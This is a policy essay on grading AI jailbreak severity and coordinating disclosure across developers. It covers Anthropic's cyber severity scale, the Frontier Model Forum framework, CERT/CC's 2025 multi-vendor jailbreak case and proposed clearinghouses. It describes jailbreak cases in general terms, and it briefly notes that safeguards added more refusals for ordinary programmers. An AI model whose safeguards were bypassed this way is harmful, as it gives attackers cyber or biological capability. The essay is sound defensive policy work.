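A grade can affect how fast a developer acts. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it has confirmed the severity. A grade can also determine what the finder earns. OpenAI may pay less for a biology jailbreak that works on only some of the company's questions. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the Mozilla-founded bug bounty programme 0DIN, sets a pass mark of 70% on some tests for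 submissions to the programme. Governments have no agreed standard for when to intervene, but Anthropic hopes a shared scale will at least let officials and developers discuss a jailbreak in the same terms.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes, adds the scores and converts the total into a level.

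| Axis | What earns a high score | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output at the level of an expert hacker, or that greatly speeds up experts | Nothing beyond what existing tools can do |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single software flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try, and the model does most of the work | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
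| Discoverability | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret |

Capability gain matters most. Assessors measure it against what attackers already have, such as vulnerability scanners, public collections of attack code and other AI models. An assessor who scores the gain as zero grades the jailbreak CJS-0 without considering other factors, such as how easy it is to use. Unreliable output lowers the score because, if only an expert can tell which of the model's answers work, the attacker still needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

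Capability gain is about skill at hacking and ease of weaponization is about skill at using language models, so a jailbreak that only an experienced prompter can use could still get the top score for capability gain.

Assessors may raise the computed level but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of when they might raise it: the model has revealed something severe in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; no fix is likely soon; or the jailbreak is much more dangerous when combined with another. This rule stops a company from arguing down a high total afterwards, but a company that wants a low grade from the start can still get one by scoring the capability gain as zero.

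Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is rated CJS-0 because ordinary tutorials already explain it.

A jailbreak scores higher on the discoverability axis if its finder posts it online than if they keep it secret. That makes sense for deciding what to fix first, since a public jailbreak is more urgent. But if developers tied rewards to the total score, they would pay careful researchers less than careless ones. Anthropic's cyber programme doesn't pay, so the problem hasn't arisen there.

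### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, logging software built into a huge number of programs. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic's draft describes a hypothetical jailbroken model that finds this flaw at two different times. In December 2021, the jailbreak is severe, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the same behaviour is graded CJS-0.

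The 2021 case also shows why assessors need the power to raise a grade. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth, which would lower its total. But Anthropic counts a new critical flaw in widely used software as one reason to set the grade above the computed level.

Anthropic uses a similar baseline to decide what Fable 5 should refuse. It wants the classifiers to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find. It puts searches for flaws that other models or tools can find in a low-risk category, although the safety margin still blocks many of these searches. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only this category.

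A moving baseline helps set priorities, because a company with ten open reports should start with the one that gives attackers something new. But with this baseline, one company's weak safeguards can also lower the grade of another company's jailbreak. If a rival's model will already do the same task, the capability gain is zero, even though the safeguard failed just as badly. In an extreme case, two companies with equally weak safeguards could each point to the other's model and grade their own jailbreaks CJS-0. A final version should specify whether a rival's jailbroken model counts as an existing tool.

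### Grading Amazon's finding

Amazon's finding shows how much depends on the baseline. What follows is an illustration, not an official grade.

Anthropic says weaker models found the same flaws and reproduced the one demonstration of an exploit. The capability gain is therefore zero, so the scoring stops and the finding is graded CJS-0.

If an assessor gave the capability gain even a low score above zero, the other three axes would also count, and the simplicity that Anthropic cited in its defence would raise the grade. A simple technique is easy to discover and takes little prompting skill, so it would score high for discoverability and probably for ease of weaponization. The manual steps that Amazon's researchers needed afterwards would lower the ease of weaponization score somewhat. Even so, a change in one person's judgement on the first axis could put the finding well above CJS-0.

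Several outsiders agreed with Anthropic's judgement. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with Amazon's report. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* describes an open letter she signed, in which more than 100 security experts and executives argued that other models could find software flaws too. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also called the jailbreak minor at most, though it acknowledged knowing very little about the details.

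These opinions make a zero plausible for the flaws in Amazon's report. But those flaws were easy to find, so somebody should try the technique on harder ones before giving the technique itself a zero.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, described the choice of baseline as an open question a year before the dispute, in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

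Anthropic blocked the technique anyway, which led to more refusals for ordinary programmers. If both sides had accepted the scale in June, a CJS-0 grade would have been a good argument for leaving the safeguards unchanged.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari writes in *Explained* that it covers only cybersecurity, as Anthropic's draft does. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

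*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls the two documents strikingly similar, though Tom's Hardware, which published it, couldn't confirm that Anthropic contributed to the second. The Forum's four axes are almost the same as Anthropic's, each is scored from 0 to 3, and its baseline also moves. But the Forum groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery under likelihood, then adds the two. A developer could use this split to pay finders by severity alone, which would remove the penalty for keeping a jailbreak secret.

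The capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. The ceiling presumably keeps a jailbreak with a very small gain from getting a high total by being broad, easy and public, as it might if the scores were simply added. A zero means that a company should deal with the problem under its ordinary policies and security ratings, and the Forum stresses that it doesn't mean the jailbreak is harmless.

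A jailbreak gets a 3 for capability gain if the jailbroken model performs about as well at cyberattacks as it would with no safeguards. This is easier to measure than "expert level", because a tester can run the same tasks on the jailbroken model and on an unprotected copy. OpenAI made a similar comparison when it tested its best jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol. But only the developer and anyone it trusts with an unprotected copy can do this, so an independent finder would have to rely on the company for the most important score.

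### How this differs from grading software flaws

Both scales resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The base score, the core of a CVSS rating, combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much an attacker could harm the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the affected system.

The CVSS base score doesn't depend on what other tools can do. Log4Shell still has the 10 it got in 2021 because CVSS measures the danger to someone running the flawed software, and an old server with Log4Shell is as exposed as ever. A jailbreak that finds Log4Shell drops to CJS-0 because CJS measures how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, and every scanner now detects that flaw.

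CVSS also makes it easier for finders to dispute a vendor's score. The formula is public and most of the inputs are facts about the software, so a finder can calculate their own score and show how they got it. Finders can partly do this for a jailbreak by trying the same task on other models, but they may not have access to all the tools that belong in the baseline.

Jailbreaks are also harder to describe precisely than most software flaws. A software flaw usually affects particular versions of a program, and an exploit often works every time. A jailbreak may work on one attempt in five, and it may stop working when the developer adjusts a classifier without changing the version number. A useful grade would therefore have to include the date, the model and its settings, and the number of attempts.

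### When is a jailbreak universal?

"Universal jailbreak" was already the field's closest equivalent to a severity grade, but organisations define it differently. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a FAR.AI press release, describes it as a reusable jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a domain. OpenAI's biology bounty pays its top reward for a single prompt that gets all five of the bounty's questions answered.

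Anthropic's bounty rules define a universal jailbreak as a technique that reliably gets forbidden answers whatever the request. Its June post on Fable 5 describes a prompt that unlocks an entire class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic gives no percentage in either.

Consider an invented jailbreak that works on 60 of FAR.AI's 72 biology requests, or 83%, and on four of OpenAI's five questions.

| Definition | Verdict on the invented jailbreak |
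|---|---|
| FAR.AI: over three quarters of requests in a domain | Universal |
| OpenAI's bounty: one prompt, all five questions | Not universal, though it might earn a smaller reward |
| Anthropic: a whole class of harmful behaviour | Depends on whether 83% is reliable enough, and on whether the 12 failures have something in common |

If the jailbreak had an independent 83% chance of working on each question, it would work on all five only about 40% of the time (0.83⁵ ≈ 0.40), so failing on at least one would be the more likely result. To have an even chance of working on all five, it would need to work on about 87% of such questions.

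OpenAI's rule is stricter because it requires a perfect score, but it covers far fewer requests. A participant who knows the five questions can adjust a prompt until it works on all of them, and that prompt might fail on most of the other 72. Neither test is simply harder than the other, so a report of "no universal jailbreak found" means little unless it includes the definition used.

By 11 February 2025, one participant in Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge had passed all eight levels, but Anthropic's Jan Leike said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder's *Claude Jailbreak results are in, and the hackers won* (2025). The participant had obtained every forbidden answer without finding one technique that worked for all of them. Anthropic later paid the winners $55,000 in total.

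The distinction matters, but a reader told only that there was no universal jailbreak could easily have thought that nobody had got all the answers. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025) reports that the best participants in the company's earlier private test got answers to five of the ten questions. That count is more informative than "none", and testers could always publish it.

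The severity scales score breadth and mostly avoid the word "universal". Under the Forum's framework, a jailbreak gets the top score for scope if it works in at least two unrelated areas of cyberattack, such as finding flaws and writing malware, without specific redesign. A jailbreak can be universal by any of these definitions and still be rated CJS-0 if other tools can already do everything it unlocks.

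### Who checks the developer's grade?

Currently, the developer usually grades reports about its own product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that outsiders often can't see the grading rubrics and that the rubrics differ between companies, so one company may treat a finding as critical while another considers it minor. Hiding the rubric also makes it harder for outsiders to notice when a company underrates a jailbreak to protect its reputation.

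Gleave's organisation finds jailbreaks, so he has an interest in having them taken seriously. Companies also sometimes disclose bad results, as OpenAI did when it reported that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, a finder has little recourse if a company marks down their report. Some Hacker News users complained about this in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, because participants have to stay silent even if OpenAI rejects their submission.

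Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for an expert in the field to tell whether a jailbreak qualifies as severe. They also propose letting finders appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count the case in published statistics. A company that often overruled the experts would then have to explain why.

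Developers have good reasons to keep part of a rubric private, as they do with their test questions. A detailed biology rubric would help an attacker check whether an answer was complete. Participants could also tailor their jailbreaks to the rubric's wording instead of looking for ones that would help a real attacker. Neither reason applies to the general criteria. Anthropic has published its grading axes and worked examples for cyber, and a biology rubric could likewise describe the levels publicly while keeping the checklists for individual questions secret.

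An expert who hears an appeal would have to see dangerous material, and few people are both qualified and cleared to do so. The company shouldn't choose the expert by itself, the way Anthropic did when it showed Amazon's report to Moussouris. Because an appeal takes time, the company should start working on a fix before the appeal ends.

Public rubrics wouldn't make the graders independent of the companies that write the rubrics. Techzine describes Anthropic as trying to write rules for the whole industry, and the Forum's members include the companies whose models its framework will grade. Developers know the most about their safeguards, so they should help write the scale. But their interests matter most in the choice of baseline, so it would be better for someone else to choose it, perhaps a government institute or a central body that grades reports for every company.

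### What exists for biology

Biology has no public equivalent of the CJS scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic both grade submissions to their biology bounties against rubrics that participants can't see. They name BioTIER as an existing standard that a public rubric could draw on, and want developers to agree on severity scales for other catastrophic risks as well as cyber.

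0DIN publishes a scoring method, the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF). *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes a March update that covers chemical and biological threats and genetic manipulation, among other subjects. Software scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content it contains. That score counts toward an overall score from 0 to 10, which also reflects how many companies and models are affected and how easily someone can adapt the technique to other subjects.

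Researchers can check JEF scores themselves, which they can't do with the bounties' grades. But JEF doesn't score capability gain, so an answer copied from a textbook could score as high as one with information not found in any textbook. JEF also scores whether an answer contains the expected content, not whether its instructions would work.

Adding a capability-gain axis for biology would be difficult. An assessor can check a cyber jailbreak by running a scanner or another model on the same code to see whether it finds the flaw. But learning whether an answer about a pathogen would help someone more than the published literature requires specialist judgement and perhaps laboratory work, and laboratory work is slow and can itself be dangerous.

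The zero-gain rule also suits biology less well. Log4Shell's score dropped to CJS-0 partly because defenders could by then find and repair the flaw. If a biology jailbreak's score dropped to zero because several other models gave the same instructions, nobody would be safer. A biology scale could deal with this by recording two scores, one for what the jailbreak adds to existing sources and one for how much harm the information could do, whatever its source.

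## Who should coordinate a flaw that affects several developers?

When one jailbreak works on several companies' models, the job of telling them all usually falls to the person who found it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Notifying a dozen organisations, as a careful researcher might want to, could take a day or more of filling in forms, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). If the researcher went through a bounty first, the bounty's secrecy terms may forbid telling anyone else.

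Software companies have long had the same problem, because a flaw in shared code can affect hundreds of products. They usually rely on a go-between to coordinate the response.

### How CERT/CC coordinates software flaws

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated disclosure since it opened in 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*. When a finder sends in a report, the centre's analysts check it and decide whether to take the case. They can decline even a valid report, for example because the flaw is minor or they are short of time.

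If coordinators accept a case, they contact the affected vendors, set an embargo, and help develop and test patches. They also try to warn downstream vendors, which build the flawed software into their own products. When the embargo ends, they usually publish an advisory called a vulnerability note.

The embargo typically lasts 45 days, and CERT/CC's policy is to publish whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC announced this deadline in October 2000, as Menke (2000) reported in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains the deadline as a compromise. Large organisations already find 45 days difficult, but finders who see no prospect of responsible publication often feel they have to publish the flaw themselves to make the vendor act.

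The finder can publish at any time, but CERT/CC decides when to publish its own vulnerability note. A vendor can negotiate that date but can't veto the note. If the vendor disagrees with CERT/CC's analysts, they publish its statement alongside their own assessment.

### An imagined jailbreak report

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets detailed answers about dangerous pathogens from four companies' models, and sends it to CERT/CC.

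The case could stall at the first check. An analyst can confirm many software flaws on a private test machine, but to confirm this jailbreak they would have to send the prompt to four live services, which would probably breach their terms unless the companies had agreed to it. CERT/CC's parent institute has an AI security response team, but biologists would then be needed to judge whether the answers would help a person make a weapon.

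Notifying everyone is also difficult. The four developers are easy to identify, but each model reaches users through many products. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which has several versions and modes and is available through Anthropic's website, its programming interface and products such as the coding tool Cursor. The prompt might fail in one of these and work in another. Most of the reporting forms they surveyed have a specific field only for the model's name.

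CERT/CC's policy is to shorten its embargo for especially serious threats, but publishing a working pathogen prompt early would mainly help attackers. The policy also allows the centre to delay publication or not publish at all. Still, the centre would need a separate rule for jailbreaks, so that in serious cases it notifies developers sooner and releases the details later.

The note on this jailbreak could list the affected models, the developers that replied, and the results of any retest, but it couldn't point customers to a patch.

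### What happened in a real case

CERT/CC has already coordinated the disclosure of jailbreaks that affected several developers. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (CERT/CC, 2025) describes two techniques, reported by different people, that worked with almost identical wording on services including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

The centre notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X, for its Grok chatbot, on 8 April. It published on 25 April, so the first five had 50 days and X had 17. A coordinator that sets one publication date has to notify all the developers at about the same time to give them equal time to respond.

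CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had made statements and changed their services to stop the jailbreaks. But its note includes a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's architecture. For the other six vendors listed, CERT/CC recorded the status as "Unknown" and said it had received no statement. Microsoft has no entry in the list of vendors' replies, although its Copilot is listed as an affected service.

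The case shows that an outside body can notify competing developers and publish without their permission. It is much weaker evidence that coordination leads to fixes, since readers can't tell which companies changed what. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low severity on their own, so it didn't have to decide how to handle one as dangerous as the imagined prompt.

### FLARE-AI and the standard report

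Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed a process for disclosing AI flaws in general, not just security vulnerabilities. Participants at a workshop later that year called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes for AI and better infrastructure for sharing findings, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. In 2025, Longpre and others developed these ideas into a proposal that included a centre to coordinate reports across developers.

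FLARE-AI, an open-source tool released in July 2026, puts part of that proposal into practice. To design it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The existing forms asked for much of the same information but varied widely in scope and length. One of OpenAI's had seven fields and another organisation's had 53. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously.

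FLARE-AI accepts reports of any kind of flaw in any general-purpose AI system. Reporters state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool directs people with such material to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Everyone else fills in up to 30 fields, six of them required. The tool then produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients. The reporter can send it to them or just download it.

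A finder can report the flaw to CERT/CC through VINCE, its case-management platform. CERT/CC's analysts can then look for the same weakness in other companies' products, which a single finder rarely has time to do.

There is little evidence so far that the tool is being used. Zhu and colleagues released it as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It is probably more useful today for identifying whom to notify than for sending the reports. Security researchers tried early prototypes on real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to changes in the form, but Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether the tool increases reporting or speeds up fixes.

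### Sharing among developers

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind one of the draft severity scales, runs a private information exchange for its member firms, which include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as likely attackers, and dangerous new capabilities. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary, restricted to members, and limited to major risks such as CBRN weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

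About a year later, the Forum announced that members had used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, among other things. This is better evidence of use than there is for FLARE-AI, but it comes from the organisation that runs the exchange. The Forum's *Progress Update* doesn't give the number of jailbreaks, the companies that supplied them or the fixes that followed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to use the exchange heavily and to publish how much they use it. Developers could publish a yearly count without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

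The exchange could solve much of the problem for jailbreaks that members already know about. But an outside finder has to report the flaw to a member and hope that the member shares it, and a developer outside the Forum may never hear about it. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies.

### The US government's clearinghouse

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. The order is about flaws in ordinary software rather than flaws in AI, and it doesn't mention jailbreaks. AI models now find software flaws in large numbers, and the clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for them, confirm them and help distribute patches.

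The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The Treasury runs it with the Pentagon and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. Officials described the participants only as open-source software partners and critical infrastructure companies, according to Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026). SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that Anthropic was likely to join, and that the administration hadn't explained who would run daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data.

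CISA has since launched software that screens incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify become cases in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reports that a CISA official said in late October that the platform was being prepared to handle hundreds of thousands of cases. Experts interviewed in August thought that the government had oversold Gold Eagle but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first, according to Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*.

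If someone used a jailbroken model to find a new flaw in banking software, Gold Eagle could coordinate the software's repair, but the order doesn't give it the job of telling other AI developers about the jailbreak. CISA could add that job without building a new system, since reports from both Gold Eagle and FLARE-AI can end up in VINCE.

### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. They write that their ideas overlap with proposals from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, among others. The clearinghouse would have four functions, and other organisations already partly perform some of them.

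| Proposed function | What exists now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Take in reports all year from users and researchers, after checking who they are | FLARE-AI; CERT/CC's reporting form | Reliable delivery to every developer; a secure route for dangerous material |
| Grade reports against one standard, with help from outside specialists | Two draft scales for cyber jailbreaks | A scale for biology; a grader that developers don't control |
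| Notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once, set an embargo and help developers share fixes | CERT/CC's notices and embargoes; the Forum's private exchange | Public confirmation of fixes; help for developers outside the Forum |
| Credit and pay finders after the embargo, and publish statistics | CERT/CC's credits; developers' own bounties | Pay for reports that cover several companies; public figures on how long fixes take |

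Someone who reports a flaw to CERT/CC can still publish whenever they like, but the clearinghouse would make people sign the same narrow secrecy agreement that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want for bounties. This is a reasonable condition for access to a shared channel.

The most valuable thing a clearinghouse could provide may be statistics. Nobody outside the companies currently knows whether a typical universal jailbreak keeps working for two days or six months. A clearinghouse could publish how long fixes take for each model without describing any attack, which would put pressure on slow companies to explain their delays.

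Participating developers could compromise the clearinghouse's independence, because they would fund the bounties and help write the grading standard. The clearinghouse could reduce this conflict of interest by collecting a fixed fee in advance, so that a high grade for a jailbreak wouldn't add to the affected company's bill.

The clearinghouse would also need to handle a large number of reports. Participants in a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which gives software flaws their standard identification numbers, said AI-generated findings were already adding to everyone's workload. Jailbreaks could add even more. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 alone, many of them probably near-copies, and a clearinghouse that opened a case for each would soon have more than its analysts could handle. It should group reports by the weakness the attacks exploit, which is difficult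 when nobody outside the company can see why an attack worked.

### Would a central store be a target?

A collection of working jailbreaks would be worth stealing. Longpre and colleagues warn that centralising information about flaws attracts attackers, and they designed FLARE-AI not to store reports centrally.

Government systems may not be a safer place to keep flaw reports. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that, in November 2026, part of the US Treasury was investigating unauthorised access to some of its systems, and the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had found a breach of an unclassified network. The Treasury is one of the agencies that run Gold Eagle, though these incidents don't show that Gold Eagle itself is insecure.

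A service that keeps no reports can't follow up with a developer that hasn't replied, notice that two people have found the same weakness, or publish how long fixes take. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their clearinghouse to do all three and also to host shared data for training classifiers, which would be its most attractive target for attackers.

A clearinghouse could get most of the benefit with much less risk by keeping only a general description of each flaw, the affected models and the dates. The finder could encrypt the working prompt and send it directly to each developer. Developers could share training data through the Forum, which already has arrangements for confidential exchange. An intruder could still gain useful information about which models had unfixed weaknesses, but wouldn't get working prompts. The clearinghouse would also have to protect its list of finders, because criminals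 might want to recruit or threaten people who can break safeguards.

### Would developers fear what they have been told?

Some developers may already ignore reports because a record of known risks could be used against them in a negligence case. A company that doesn't reply to a researcher's email can later claim that nobody relevant read it. It would be much harder to make that claim about a dated notice from a recognised clearinghouse, so the company would have more reason to act. But the legal risk of having such notices on record also gives companies a reason not to join any scheme that creates them.

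The legal position is unsettled even for software. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies considering Gold Eagle to think about how it will handle liability and confidentiality. In a May paper, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage information sharing. Broad immunity would go too far, since it would protect companies that ignored warnings. Anthropic opposed SB 3444, the liability bill that OpenAI at first supported, as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". A narrower law could bar the use of a report as evidence against a developer that fixed the flaw before the embargo ended, which would give developers a legal reason to read the reports they receive.

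### Would companies join?

Several developers might not take part if coordination is voluntary. Senator Mark Warner made a similar objection to Gold Eagle the day after Trump signed the order. He told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a purely voluntary scheme would put the banking system and national security at risk, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Bessent replied that the order balanced innovation and safety well.

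For jailbreaks, however, the most urgent step is warning the affected developers, which doesn't require them to be members. CERT/CC notified seven developers in 2025 without requiring any of them to join anything. A clearinghouse should also warn non-members, because withholding a warning would leave the public at risk over a company's decision not to join. It could reserve shared training data and a say in the grading standard for members.

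A clearinghouse can't confirm a fix without the developer's cooperation. It needs test accounts that the developer won't ban and someone at the company who will respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies promise to join a shared severity framework if their competitors do. The same conditional promise could work for a clearinghouse, because it would reassure each company that it wasn't the only one exposing its failures.

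### Would governments use reports to block models?

This objection has become much stronger since June, when Amazon's report helped bring about the suspension of Fable 5. Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan, governments would hear about a serious jailbreak at the same time as developers, before anyone had tried to fix it. A company that expected a ban would press for low severity grades.

A government's promise not to overreact may provide little assurance. Trump's order of 2 June stated that its section on new models didn't authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export powers to require a licence for Fable 5.

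Keeping governments out would be worse, because officials may need to warn people at risk. The clearinghouse could instead send its first notice to a technical body such as CAISI or UK AISI, with the grade, the evidence behind it and the developer's expected date for a fix. It should also publish which agencies it tells and when.

Foreign developers would also worry about the US government's involvement, since CISA, a US agency, sponsors CERT/CC's vulnerability notes. The two jailbreaks of 2025 affected the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. DeepSeek still replied, but it might be less willing to if American officials began using reports to restrict models. An international network of coordinators could help by letting each developer deal mainly with the one it trusts.

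### What the law requires

Trump's June order leaves outside testing voluntary. It directs officials to design a framework that lets developers give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first law in the United States to require outside audits of leading AI developers. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. An auditor can review a company's procedures without anyone attacking its classifiers, so the law's effect on safeguards will depend on what auditors have to examine.

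The European Union's AI Act provides for incident reports on high-risk AI systems. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products more generally, has required reports of vulnerabilities and incidents since 11 September 2026, with deadlines from 24 hours to 14 days. It isn't clear that a jailbreak would count as a vulnerability under rules written for software. FLARE-AI doesn't yet produce reports in the form that regulators such as the EU's AI Office require.

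Incident reporting also starts too late for this purpose. A researcher who finds a jailbreak before anyone has misused it may have no incident to report, and a developer's duty to inform a regulator doesn't give that researcher anyone to contact. Lawmakers could fill this gap by requiring large developers to accept jailbreak reports from anyone, acknowledge them within a few days, and tell a coordinator before the embargo ends whether they have fixed the flaw.
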